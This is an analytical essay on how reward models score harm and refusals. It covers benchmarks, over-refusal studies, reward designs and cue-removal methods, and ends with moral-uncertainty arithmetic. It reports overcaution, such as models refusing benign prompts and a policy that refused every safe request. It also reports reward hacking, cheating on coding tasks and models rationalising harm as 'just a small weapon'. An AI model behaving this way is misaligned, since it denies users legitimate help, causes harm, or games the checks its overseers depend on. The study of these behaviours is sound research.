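*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models. Its safety section has 740 pairs of responses. Refusing is the right choice in 490 of them: 100 with dangerous requests, 100 with offensive requests, 154 from XSTest and 136 from the Do-Not-Answer dataset. Answering is the right choice in the other 250, which use safe XSTest prompts that contain trigger words. A reward model that favoured refusals whenever a prompt contained a word like "kill" would do badly on these 250 pairs.

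If every pair counts equally, always preferring refusals earns 490/740, or 66%, which beats guessing.

The team tested more than 80 systems: reward models, LLM judges, and chat models trained with DPO, whose output probabilities can be converted into scores. The table gives accuracies for seven of them, with D calculated from the two XSTest columns.

| System | Dangerous | Offensive | XSTest, refusal right | XSTest, answer right | D |
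|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 93.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% | 87.2% | 0.87 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.0% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 93.6% | 0.91 |
| OpenAssistant reward model (6.9B) | 11.0% | 76.0% | 84.4% | 59.2% | 0.44 |
| Safe RLHF cost model | 99.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 35.2% | 0.35 |
| Safe RLHF helpfulness model | 3.0% | 28.0% | 15.6% | 78.8% | −0.06 |
| GPT-4o, as an LLM judge | 81.0% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 0.92 |
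| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, trained with DPO | 91.0% | 73.0% | 76.0% | 42.0% | 0.18 |

The best reward models do more than prefer refusals. ArmoRM chose the refusal for every unsafe XSTest prompt but for only 12.8% of the safe ones. Trigger words alone can't explain this difference, because the safe prompts contain them too.

The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained for Safe RLHF comes much closer to preferring refusals regardless of the prompt. It chose the refusal for 64.8% of the safe prompts, where a perfect grader of harm would do so about half the time. With 250 prompts, the excess is too large to be chance and suggests that the cost model gives refusals some credit beyond their harmlessness, although slight risks in some of the full answers may justify part of the difference.

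An overall average hides this behaviour. The published safety average for the cost model is 81.8%, but weighting every pair equally, as the paper says it does, gives about 74% from the same results. That is only eight points above the score for always refusing.

Training data alone can shift the preference for refusals. Zephyr-7b-alpha and zephyr-7b-beta are DPO-trained chat models that differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data, and the filtering for beta removed refusals. Alpha's accuracy was 48% on dangerous requests and 58% on offensive ones, while beta's was 30% and 32%. On safe XSTest prompts, their accuracy was nearly equal, at 96.8% for alpha and 97.6% for beta.

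### Dangerous and offensive requests

Of the 81 systems in the full results, 66 were more accurate on offensive requests than on dangerous ones, 14 were more accurate on dangerous requests, and one tied. Among the 25 dedicated reward models, 21 were more accurate on offensive requests, three were more accurate on dangerous ones, and one tied. If scores followed severity, we might expect the opposite, because helping to hurt someone is usually worse than telling an ugly joke.

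With 100 pairs in each set, chance could easily produce a gap as small as ArmoRM's four points, but not Starling's thirteen. The systems also all scored the same 200 pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few odd pairs could skew the results for many systems at once.

This pattern fits the cue hypothesis, because offensive text usually contains offensive words, while dangerous instructions can be polite. But the two sets use different prompts and responses, so there are other possible explanations. Dangerous instructions that work are also detailed and responsive, which a general-purpose reward model has learned to favour. An offensive reply may have fewer of the qualities the model favours. The OpenAssistant model preferred the harmful text for 89 of the 100 dangerous requests, yet chose the refusal for 84.4% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. Something particular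 to those 100 pairs, such as the quality of the harmful answers, probably explains part of its failure.

The two RewardBench sets show that reward models often miss dangerous content that isn't offensive, but this doesn't establish that the models rate such content as less severe. A controlled test would make the harm worse while holding the request and the quality of the help constant.

### Four responses instead of two

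*RewardBench 2* (2025) has 1,865 prompts in six subsets, one of them for safety. Each prompt has four responses, only one of which is right, so guessing earns 25%. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would pick the right response out of four only about 73% of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent, so scores on this benchmark aren't comparable with scores on the original RewardBench. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used both benchmarks to test LLM judges.

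Comparing the scores of three wrong responses to the same prompt could show whether a reward model scores worse harms lower, but accuracy only measures whether the right response ranks first. Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, and the six that put the right one first all count as correct. If the wrong responses were an insult, a petty swindle and a plan to steal someone's savings, a model could rank the insult last without lowering its accuracy.

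One subset, called Ties, does use the distances between scores. Its prompts have several correct answers. A model does well if every correct answer beats every incorrect one, and if the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The same idea would work for severity. Take two petty harms, p₁ and p₂, that differ only in wording, and one grave harm, g, all in response to the same prompt. The test would be

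min(s(p₁), s(p₂)) − s(g) > |s(p₁) − s(p₂)|

A model fails if rewording a petty harm changes its score as much as replacing that harm with a grave one. Passing would show that the model's scores don't depend mainly on wording, but not that they are proportional to severity. Researchers may drop the part of the benchmark that measures gaps between scores. *Beyond Rubrics*, for example, excluded the Ties subset because it didn't suit the paper's method, and kept the 1,763 prompts that only require picking the best response.

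### RM-Bench and the effect of style

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the substance of a response from its style. For each of 157 safe XSTest prompts, GPT-4o wrote a full answer and then, when instructed to be overcautious, a refusal. For each of 284 harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusal, and a version of Llama 3.1 without safety training wrote the harmful answer.

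The team then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The right response in an average safety pair grew from 25 tokens to 385. Comparing every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one gives nine combinations, which the benchmark sorts into three levels:

- **Easy:** the right response has the more elaborate style.
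- **Normal:** both have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best models tested, had an average accuracy of 70.1%, but only 46.6% at the hard level, below the 50% expected from guessing. Both figures average over chat, code, maths and safety, so the drop on safety pairs alone could be larger or smaller.

In an example from the paper, the reward model URM gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" wrongly replacing "superposition". Adding a further clause to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. A single word can also turn safe advice about cleaning products into dangerous advice, and a model that scored such changes this way would give both versions nearly the same score.

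A reward model can resist style and still rely on refusal phrases. A model that always prefers refusals would get 284 of the 441 safety pairs right (64%) at each of the easy, normal and hard levels. It would look perfectly robust to style, and only the separate results for safe and harmful prompts would show its bias. The response pairs for harmful prompts may contain another cue, because the refusal and the harmful answer came from different models. Liu and colleagues had planned to use the same language model for both responses so that authorship couldn't indicate which was correct. GPT-4o may have removed some traces of authorship when it rewrote the responses in plainer styles.

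### How confidence shifts when the wording changes

A change of wording can move the scores without changing the winner. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, measured these smaller shifts in 26 systems, most of them reward models and the rest LLM judges and DPO-trained models. For each pair they converted the scores into M, the Bradley–Terry probability that the right response wins, which they call confidence. They then altered the prompt or the responses and calculated a new confidence, M′. The effect size is

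e = mean(M − M′) / standard deviation(M − M′)

The value is positive when confidence in the right response fell and negative when it rose. The researchers tested only for falls. To check whether a fall could be due to chance, they repeatedly flipped the signs of the differences at random and counted how often the result was at least as large as the real one.

Five of the ten alterations change the prompt by adding quotation marks, odd spacing, a random username, a random web link, or typos. The other five change the responses through synonyms, greater length, Markdown, translation, or translation combined with Markdown. Confidence stayed fairly stable on maths and code but shifted a good deal on safety.

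Zang and colleagues report results separately for RM-Bench's safe prompts, where answering is correct, and its harmful prompts, where refusing is correct. If confidence in the correct response falls on safe prompts and rises on harmful ones, the alteration has shifted the scores towards refusals in general. The reverse pattern means a shift towards answers.

| Alteration and reward model | Effect, safe prompts | Effect, harmful prompts | Shift |
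|---|---|---|---|
| Random username, FsfairX | 0.871 | −0.892 | Towards refusals |
| Random username, ArmoRM | −0.176 | 0.749 | Towards answers |
| Random username, Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2 | −0.035 | 0.002 | Almost none |
| Extra quotation marks, InternLM2-20B | −1.003 | 0.536 | Towards answers |
| Longer responses, ArmoRM | 0.357 | −1.720 | Towards refusals |
| Longer responses, InternLM2-20B | −0.478 | 0.458 | Towards answers |
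| Typos in the prompt, ArmoRM | 0.519 | 0.603 | Less confident in both |

Adding a meaningless username after the request moved FsfairX towards refusals and ArmoRM towards answers, while one Skywork model hardly reacted. The username doesn't make either response more harmful, so this is some of the clearest evidence that some reward models' preference for refusals depends partly on surface cues. It also shows that which cues matter, and in which direction, varies from model to model.

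Replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered confidence in 14 of the 26 systems on safe prompts and in 17 on harmful ones. On the safety section of RewardBench 2, synonyms significantly lowered confidence in 17 systems, and lengthening the response did so in 19. These results for altered responses need more caution because some of the rewriting changed the content. In the paper's example of a lengthened response, the original correctly gives the 23rd of a month as a Tuesday, but the longer version gives it as a Wednesday, an error that ought to lower a reward model's confidence.

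Effect sizes don't show how far the model's confidence in the right response moved. If confidence dropped from 99% to 98% in nearly every pair, the effect size would be very large because the drop was consistent, but the right response would still score higher every time.

### Testing for apologies

None of these ten alterations adds an apology or a refusal sentence. RewardBench and RM-Bench don't isolate such wording either, because in their pairs the reply with the refusal phrase is normally also the one that withholds harmful content. The missing case is a reply that apologises, refuses and then helps anyway. Feng and colleagues tested safety guards by comparing the effect of an added refusal with that of an added unrelated sentence. The same comparison would also work for a reward model or an LLM judge. The two sentences should be about equally long, so that length can't explain the difference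 in score.

*SciHazard* found that safety warnings distorted StrongReject's scores. Apologies might distort a reward model's scores in a similar way, but apologies and warnings are worded differently, and StrongReject is a different kind of scorer.

### What accuracy on pairs leaves out

Suppose three reward models score a refusal above a harmful answer by the following numbers of points:

| Harmful answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
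|---|---|---|---|
| How to sneak into a cinema | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| How to defraud a pensioner | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| How to poison a water supply | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Models A, B and C all get 100% accuracy because each ranks the refusal higher in every pair. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish them, even though Model A's penalty grows with the severity of harm, Model B's depends only on whether the harm passes a threshold, and Model C's shrinks as severity increases.

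Confidence would show a difference, but it compresses differences where the harms are worst. Model A's penalty triples from three points for the fraud to nine for the poisoning, while its confidence rises only from 95% to 99.99%. Researchers need the raw score gaps to check the size of the penalty.

Benchmark accuracy also does not reliably predict training results. Lambert and colleagues wrote that connecting RewardBench results to usefulness in training was a crucial next step. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training. In the *Reward Auditor* experiments, a reward model's loss of confidence under altered wording predicted how much training with altered wording would hurt the policy model (rank correlation −0.88), but its change in accuracy did not. That test used ten reward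 models and covered general conversation, not safety.

Some of the missing analysis could be done without rerunning any models, because Lambert and colleagues released the individual scores behind RewardBench and the text of each response. Experts could grade the severity of the harmful answers in the dangerous and offensive sets, which would show whether the score gap between refusal and answer widens as severity rises. The gap would include any bonus for refusal phrases, but if that bonus were roughly the same for every refusal, it would raise all the gaps equally without changing how they vary with severity.

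## What happens when models are trained on cue-based or severity-based rewards

A policy model learns to produce more of whatever earns a high reward, so its behaviour after training suggests what the reward measures. If refusal phrases raise the score regardless of harm, the model should refuse many safe requests. If the score falls as harm becomes more severe, the model should be most careful where the harm is worst, and the harmful replies it still gives should be milder.

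### Evasive answers and over-refusal

The evasive replies of Anthropic's 2022 assistants fit the first prediction, and so do the refusals of safe prompts by the models that Chehbouni and colleagues trained on the same data. Newer models vary widely. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmless instructions for a robot carer. Over-refusal (declining a safe request because it resembles a harmful one) averaged 11.9%, and 44 of the models stayed below 10%. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal rates for its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

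Safety tuning can still make a model refuse far more benign prompts. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a small reasoning model refused 1.6% of the benign XSTest prompts, while two safety-tuned versions of it refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

Refusing often doesn't guarantee safety either. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, most of them a generation or more old. A model's rate of refusing safe prompts told them almost nothing about how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones (the correlation was −0.03). These are five of the models:

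| Model | Safe prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata refused two in five safe prompts and still gave harmful answers to more than one in ten toxic ones, so its refusals can't be closely tracking harm. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who had written only about being proud to be Jewish, probably because of the word "Jewish".

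For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Within each set, the task stayed the same, but the target was a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from the most tightly regulated agents and toxins. In May 2026, refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at refusing the risky prompts and answering the benign ones, though it ranked seventh in overall refusal rate. But each prompt names its target, so a model could tell the risk levels apart by reacting to the names.

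### Why refusals are weak evidence about the reward

Policy models are usually trained to imitate example replies before reinforcement learning, and this supervised stage also affects refusals. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) skipped the supervised training on ideal safety replies but kept the reward the same. The resulting model over-refused more often.

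System prompts, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation, can matter even more. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative wordings on five models and 36 of their prompts, without changing any reward between runs. Refusal rates moved by no more than 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points for the other three.

The stability of the Anthropic models has a separate explanation. Nearly all of their refusals (99.8%) carried the same reason code, so Weidener and colleagues infer that the refusals came from the service around the model, not from its weights. Anthropic runs separate classifiers that can block an exchange. It says those for Fable 5.1 will still block some benign uses out of caution, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a classifier to block fewer harmless biology requests. According to OpenAI's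 *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, that model can also apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as high risk. Each of these measures would change how many refusals a user sees without changing how a reward model scores harm.

A policy model trained on a perfect severity score could still learn to over-refuse if developers gave helpfulness almost no weight, because the slightest risk would then outweigh a useful answer.

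### Whether trained models ignore severity

*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models respond at least somewhat to severity, although examples of over-refusal can suggest that they don't. It gave each model a manager's job, a target to meet, and two options. One met the target but harmed people, and the other was harmless but performed worse. The harm affected either 5% or 15% of the people involved, and the benefit was either 10% or 50%. Twenty-five annotators rated how much more harmful one option was than the other.

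With the benefit held at 50%, all the models avoided the harmful option more often when it affected 15% of people than when it affected 5%. They also avoided it more often in scenarios that people judged to be worse. This second result is harder to attribute to severity alone, because the researchers split the scenarios by domain and type of harm, so the topic changed too. Together, the two results refute the claim that these models ignore severity. Avoidance rose with harm, as the ordinal standard would suggest, but the results don't show that it rose in proportion.

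In a control set covering the least severe harms, the option that met the target damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager would choose it. In a further test, the researchers added an instruction to achieve the goal because "nothing else matters".

| Model | Avoided harming people | Met the target at the cost of objects | Avoided harming people, with the added instruction |
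|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 20.5% | 97.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 97.3% | 9.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 56.0% | 84.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 88.7% | 41.5% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 12.9% | 89.6% |

Sonnet 4 protected people almost every time, but when meeting the target meant damaging a few objects, it did so only 12.9% of the time. This looks more like the line hypothesis, with any damage over the line. Gemini almost stopped protecting people after one added instruction, so even a model that responds to severity may give it very little weight.

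All the models could recognise the harm when asked. On a scale where 1 means the option meeting the target is much more harmful and 4 is neutral, people gave the scenarios an average of 2.14. The smallest model, Qwen-3-8B, gave them 1.07, the most severe rating of any model, yet it avoided the harm only 6.9% of the time. Sonnet 4 gave the mildest rating, 2.99, and avoided the harm most often. A model's ability to judge how bad a harm is is evidently separate from its tendency to avoid it, and training could improve one without the other. Simhi and colleagues tested only finished models, so we can't tell from their results whether the sensitivity to severity came from a reward or from pretraining.

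### Rewarding stated properties of a reply

Experiments that change the reward give more direct evidence. In 2024, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI built a reward in three steps from simple statements about a reply.

A written policy sorts requests into categories and assigns each category a type of reply. A hard refusal should contain a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used for requests about self-harm, should also acknowledge the user's emotional state. All other requests should get an answer.

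Second, a language model reads the reply and estimates the probability that each statement about it is true. The statements include "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" and "provides a response to at least some part of the request".

Third, a weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the score of an ordinary reward model trained only for helpfulness:

R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

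Each φ is one of the probabilities, or the probability that the reply belongs to a broader class such as "ideal". The weights w come from pairs of replies that written rules have ranked. For a request that calls for a refusal, a polite refusal beats a judgmental one, and both beat compliance. The loss for each pair is

loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse reply) − R(better reply))

which is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point.

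This reward is deliberately based on surface cues, but which cues it rewards depends on the type of request. A refusal phrase raises the score when the policy calls for a refusal and lowers it when the policy calls for an answer, so the model being trained can't score well by always refusing.

Severity plays almost no part in how this reward was trained. The policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, but the loss requires the same one-point lead over a forbidden reply whether that reply is a crude story or a plan for a violent crime. The team also counted only errors involving the ideal reply when it checked the finished reward, so a reward that scored a rude refusal below forbidden content could have passed.

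Mu and colleagues compared this method with training on human safety data, for which annotators rated replies from 1 to 7. Researchers on the team judged the results:

| Training | Replies without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The human-data figures come from a second attempt. After the first, the policy model refused every safe request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparisons for safe requests, which contained too few low-ranked refusals to teach the reward model that refusing could be wrong. This is an example of the shortcut argument from a real training run, since the policy model exploited the lack of counterexamples in the data. In another experiment, some annotators favoured replies that gave users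 at risk of self-harm a US suicide hotline number, which would not help someone outside the US.

Rule-based rewards depend heavily on the grader. OpenAI's smallest grader judged the statements correctly 44% of the time, and its largest did so 94% of the time. Policy models trained with larger graders over-refused less.

### Grading the output itself

OpenAI's later method is safe-completion training, in which Yuan and colleagues multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score:

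r = h × s

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. A reply can earn a high h by answering the question or by offering a useful alternative.

Suppose a full answer to a risky question has h = 0.9 and s = 0.5, while a general explanation with safe suggestions has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The full answer gets a reward of 0.45 and the general explanation gets 0.6, so training favours the general explanation. A bare refusal, with h = 0.1 and s = 1, gets 0.1. Unlike a reward for refusing correctly, this one encourages the policy model to produce replies between full compliance and a bare refusal.

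The formula grades severity only near the bottom of the scale, because every severe or definitive violation gets an s of 0. A working plan to rob one house and a working plan to poison a city would both get a reward of 0. A refusal with no helpful content would also get 0 if h were exactly 0.

Another graded reward, from *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), measures how much of a harmful request a reply fulfils, which is one component of severity, but not how much damage would follow. Its rubric runs from 1 for a refusal to 5 for complete, usable compliance, and its examples of a 5 include both a requested slur and working malware.

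Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training in two comparisons. The first was between two models that differed only in their safety training, and the second was between OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained to give safe completions. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model without access to the safety policy sorted the unsafe replies into four levels of harm, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. In both comparisons, the safe-completion model's unsafe replies were less harmful.

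The clearest figures come from 620 prompts about biological risk. Of o3's unsafe replies, 42.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's, including 3.7% that were highly harmful. The two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the reward.

Human reviewers, who also worked without the policy, rated replies to 2,000 prompts. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training cut the share of clearly unsafe replies by 33%. Reviewers in that comparison found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained one in 30%, with the rest tied. GPT-5 Thinking gave 50% fewer clearly unsafe replies than o3.

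This is good evidence that the whole method makes failures less severe, but it doesn't show that grading severity is the reason. Safe-completion training also changed the example replies and began to reward partial help. A model that has learned to answer in general terms will leave out dangerous details, so its mistakes may be milder even if the safety score s is only ever 0 or 1. Training a third model with that binary score and everything else unchanged would show whether grading severity makes a difference.

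The sense of proportion also may not carry over to other kinds of decision. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-5 with a reward for the content of its replies, and choosing between a manager's options is a rather different task. On ManagerBench, GPT-5 at low reasoning effort met its target only 41.5% of the time, even though doing so would harm nothing but cheap objects.

### Learning from stricter and looser guidelines

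*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a third design, which is meant to teach degrees of severity without collecting severity ratings. Its Configurable Safety Reward Model takes a conversation and a written safety guideline and estimates the probability that the last reply is safe under that guideline.

To build the training data, a language model lists kinds of violation within a category from most to least severe. For theft, the list might run from robbery through burglary to shoplifting. A language model then writes a series of guidelines. The loosest forbids only robbery, a stricter one forbids robbery and burglary, and so on. The researchers keep a pair of guidelines only if a statistical test shows that the stricter one flags more than 95% of the replies that the looser one flags.

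The reward model then scores the same reply under both guidelines. Write u for the logarithm of the odds that the reply is safe, ln(P(safe) / P(unsafe)). The loss that matches the paper's stated aim is

loss = −ln σ(u(looser guideline) − u(stricter guideline) − m)

where m is a margin. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with two guidelines in place of two replies. The paper prints the two u terms in the opposite order, which would train the model to find a reply safer under the stricter guideline. That is presumably a misprint.

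The researchers inspected 100 of the retained pairs and found 85% agreement with the intended order of strictness (a kappa of 0.7). This doesn't confirm that the language model sorted the harms correctly by severity, because a pair can pass the strictness test even if the sorting is wrong. Forbidding robbery and burglary is stricter than forbidding robbery alone, but if the model had sorted the list in reverse, forbidding shoplifting and burglary would still be stricter than forbidding shoplifting alone. The model also sorted each category separately, so the sorting provides no common scale for theft and violence.

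Jiang and colleagues tested the model on pairs of guidelines built from two datasets, and on pairs of replies from Safe RLHF in which the preferred reply was the safer one. They also removed parts of the training. "Category changes" are examples where adding or dropping a rule changes whether a reply counts as safe.

| Model | BeaverTails guideline pairs | WildGuardMix guideline pairs | Safe RLHF reply pairs |
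|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 78.2% | 64.8% | 76.3% |
| Without category changes | 76.2% | 65.7% | 76.6% |
| Without category changes or strictness pairs | 58.3% | 57.4% | 66.1% |
| Best existing model tested | 65.1% | 59.8% | 64.2% |

The effect of the strictness pairs is the difference between the second and third rows. It is 18 points on the BeaverTails pairs, but the researchers built those test pairs the same way as the training pairs, and they say the test doesn't show that the model would generalise to pairs built another way. The ten-point gain on Safe RLHF is more interesting because the model had to choose between two replies there. But Safe RLHF also supplied training data, and accuracy doesn't measure whether more serious harms get larger penalties.

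The paper also reports better calibration, meaning that replies given a 90% chance of being safe are safe about 90% of the time. A model that judged only whether a reply was safe, and not how harmful it was, could meet that standard.

Jiang and colleagues then multiplied the safety score by a helpfulness score and used the product as the reward to train policy models for five imagined settings, such as a film company and a public prosecutor's office. With their online training method, the new reward produced the best combined result in all five. In every setting, the resulting policy models were more helpful but scored lower on safety than those trained with an ordinary Llama model as the safety scorer. The experiment didn't measure how severe the remaining violations were, so the lower safety scores could reflect trivial breaches or serious ones.

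### When the reward pays for harmful answers

Training can also distort how a policy model reasons about severity. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model, to follow a constitution that prohibited gaming evaluations or helping anyone cause serious harm. They then ran two reinforcement learning experiments, each of which rewarded breaking one of those rules. One rewarded answering harmful requests that appeared in a particular format, and the other let the model earn reward by cheating on coding tasks.

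Without the constitution, the share of seriously harmful answers to new requests in that format rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Models trained on the constitution had reached 60% by then and had roughly caught up after 120 steps. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm learned about as slowly as the other models trained on a constitution, so that rule doesn't explain the delay.

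The more telling difference was in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. For the models trained on the constitution, 92% of harmful answers followed an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same reward training. Some of these arguments played down the severity of the harm, for example by describing an improvised blade as "just a small weapon" or justifying a fraud as a "non-lethal crime".

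A model can comply with the wording of a rule against *serious* harm by rating the harm as not serious. The reward favours an answer, and a low severity estimate helps the model reconcile that answer with the rule. Severity estimates in a policy model's reasoning may therefore reflect what the reward favours, so they are poor evidence that the reward graded severity correctly.

The training affected other behaviour unevenly. After being trained on the harmful requests, the original model lied more on a separate honesty test, while the models with a constitution lied only slightly more. All the models took harmful actions more often when tested as agents. After learning to cheat on coding tasks, the models with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original on simple text tasks.

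Khursheed and colleagues compared two kinds of rule-breaking, not minor and serious versions of the same kind. Their results therefore can't show whether rewarding minor harms leads a model to cause serious ones, or whether rewarding serious harms damages its character more. They also used a single model family and size, and trained only one model on each version of the constitution.

### Removing a cue from a finished reward model

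Developers who find that a reward model reacts to a surface cue may not need to retrain it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, subtracted the cue from the model's internal activations. They ran the model on answers with the cue and on matching answers without it, averaged the activations in each group, and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p. For any new answer with activations a, they computed

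a′ = a − (p · a) p

which removes the part of a that lies along p. The model then calculates its score from a′.

Fein and colleagues tested five general-purpose reward models. All of them preferred a confident wrong answer to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. Subtracting the direction for doubt reduced this bias. The method also worked for biases about the length and position of an answer, but not for sycophancy (a preference for agreeing with the user) or for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues think the last two biases are too entangled with other features for a single direction to capture.

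Some earlier corrections went too far. Developers of several newer reward models curated their data to remove a preference for long answers, and the models then penalised length and even scored some short wrong answers above long correct ones.

Researchers could try the same subtraction on refusal phrases, using pairs of replies that differ only in whether they open with "I can't help with that". The pairs would need to include replies that open with the phrase but go on to help. If they included only genuine refusals, the direction might also encode the absence of harmful content, and removing it would then make the reward model worse at recognising harm.

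Success on such a test wouldn't guarantee a better policy model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a reward that deducted points for length:

new reward = old reward − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

With the penalty weight λ at 4 or 8, replies became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when λ was 0, so the penalty caused both changes. Reinforcement learning had raised the score in another way, which the researchers call bias substitution.

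The same thing could happen with harm. Suppose a policy model can reply to a request for a fraud script with either a bare refusal or the script plus a safety warning. The reward model adds 3 points for a refusal phrase and 3 for a warning, and deducts 2 for the harm. The refusal scores 3 and the script scores 1, so the policy model learns to refuse. If developers then correct the bias towards refusal phrases by removing their bonus, the refusal scores 0, the script still scores 1, and training starts to favour the script.

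Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of replies can't be used to distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true quality of every reply is known. The trained policy model writes new replies, which may combine the remaining cues differently. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed had enough reported evidence to establish success. They recommend checking at least two policy models after optimising against the corrected reward, and measuring other cues as well as the one removed.

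Neither study tested harmlessness models or cues such as refusal phrases. Checking a harmlessness reward would require tracking apologies, warnings and tone in the new policy model's replies, and having experts separately grade the harm those replies could do.

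## What miscalibrated severity means for weighing moral considerations

A reward model that penalises grave harms too lightly may still pick the better of two replies. But if someone adds its score to something else, a consideration that should matter less can outweigh the penalty. Philosophers have worked out what such sums require in studying moral uncertainty, which concerns how people should act when they don't know which moral theory is right.

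### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that people in this position should, where possible, maximize expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. The authors sometimes write "severity of wrongness" for the same concept. To apply the rule, one multiplies each theory's value for an act by one's credence in the theory (one's confidence in it, from 0 to 1) and adds the products:

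expected choiceworthiness of a = c₁ × v₁(a) + c₂ × v₂(a) + …

Here c₁ is the credence in the first theory and v₁(a) is the value of act a on that theory. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total.

One of the book's cases shows why the rule needs magnitudes. Susan, a doctor, thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has significant moral value and that it has none. The book describes her three options in words, and the numbers here are illustrative:

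| Option | If chimpanzee welfare has no value | If it has significant value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Permissible (0) | Extremely wrong (−100) | −50 |
| B | Slightly wrong (−1) | Slightly wrong (−1) | −1 |
| C | Extremely wrong (−100) | Permissible (0) | −50 |

Option B is certain to be slightly wrong, but it looks like the sensible choice because A and C each have an even chance of something terrible. If we change each −100 to −1.5, every theory still ranks the options in the same order, but A and C now total −0.75 each and beat B, so Susan can't decide what to do from the rankings alone.

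MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule by analogy with uncertainty about facts. Suppose Sophie is sure that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. She may not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to settle that before deciding whether to eat chicken, so the same method should cover both kinds of doubt.

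For the sum to make sense, differences in value must be meaningful within each theory, which means each theory needs an interval scale. Proportional severity calibration requires the same thing. An interval scale has no fixed zero, but adding a constant to all of one theory's values shifts every act's total equally and so never changes the choice. The arbitrary constant that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves for each prompt is therefore harmless here, as long as the acts are replies to the same prompt. The theories also need a common unit, which is a bigger problem.

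### A crude joke and help with fraud

Suppose an assistant has to choose between telling a crude joke and helping with a fraud. It thinks a moral theory focused on outcomes and one focused on offence are equally likely to be correct.

| Act | Outcome-focused theory | Offence-focused theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude joke | −1 | −10 | −5.5 |
| Help with fraud | −100 | −8 | −54 |

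The joke is the better option by a wide margin. Suppose a developer has no direct measure of outcomes and uses a reward model's scores for the first theory instead. The reward model penalizes swearing more than polite dishonesty, so it gives the joke −6 and the fraud −4.

| Act | Reward score | Offence-focused theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude joke | −6 | −10 | −8 |
| Help with fraud | −4 | −8 | −6 |

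The assistant now helps with the fraud. Both columns favour it, so changing the credences wouldn't help.

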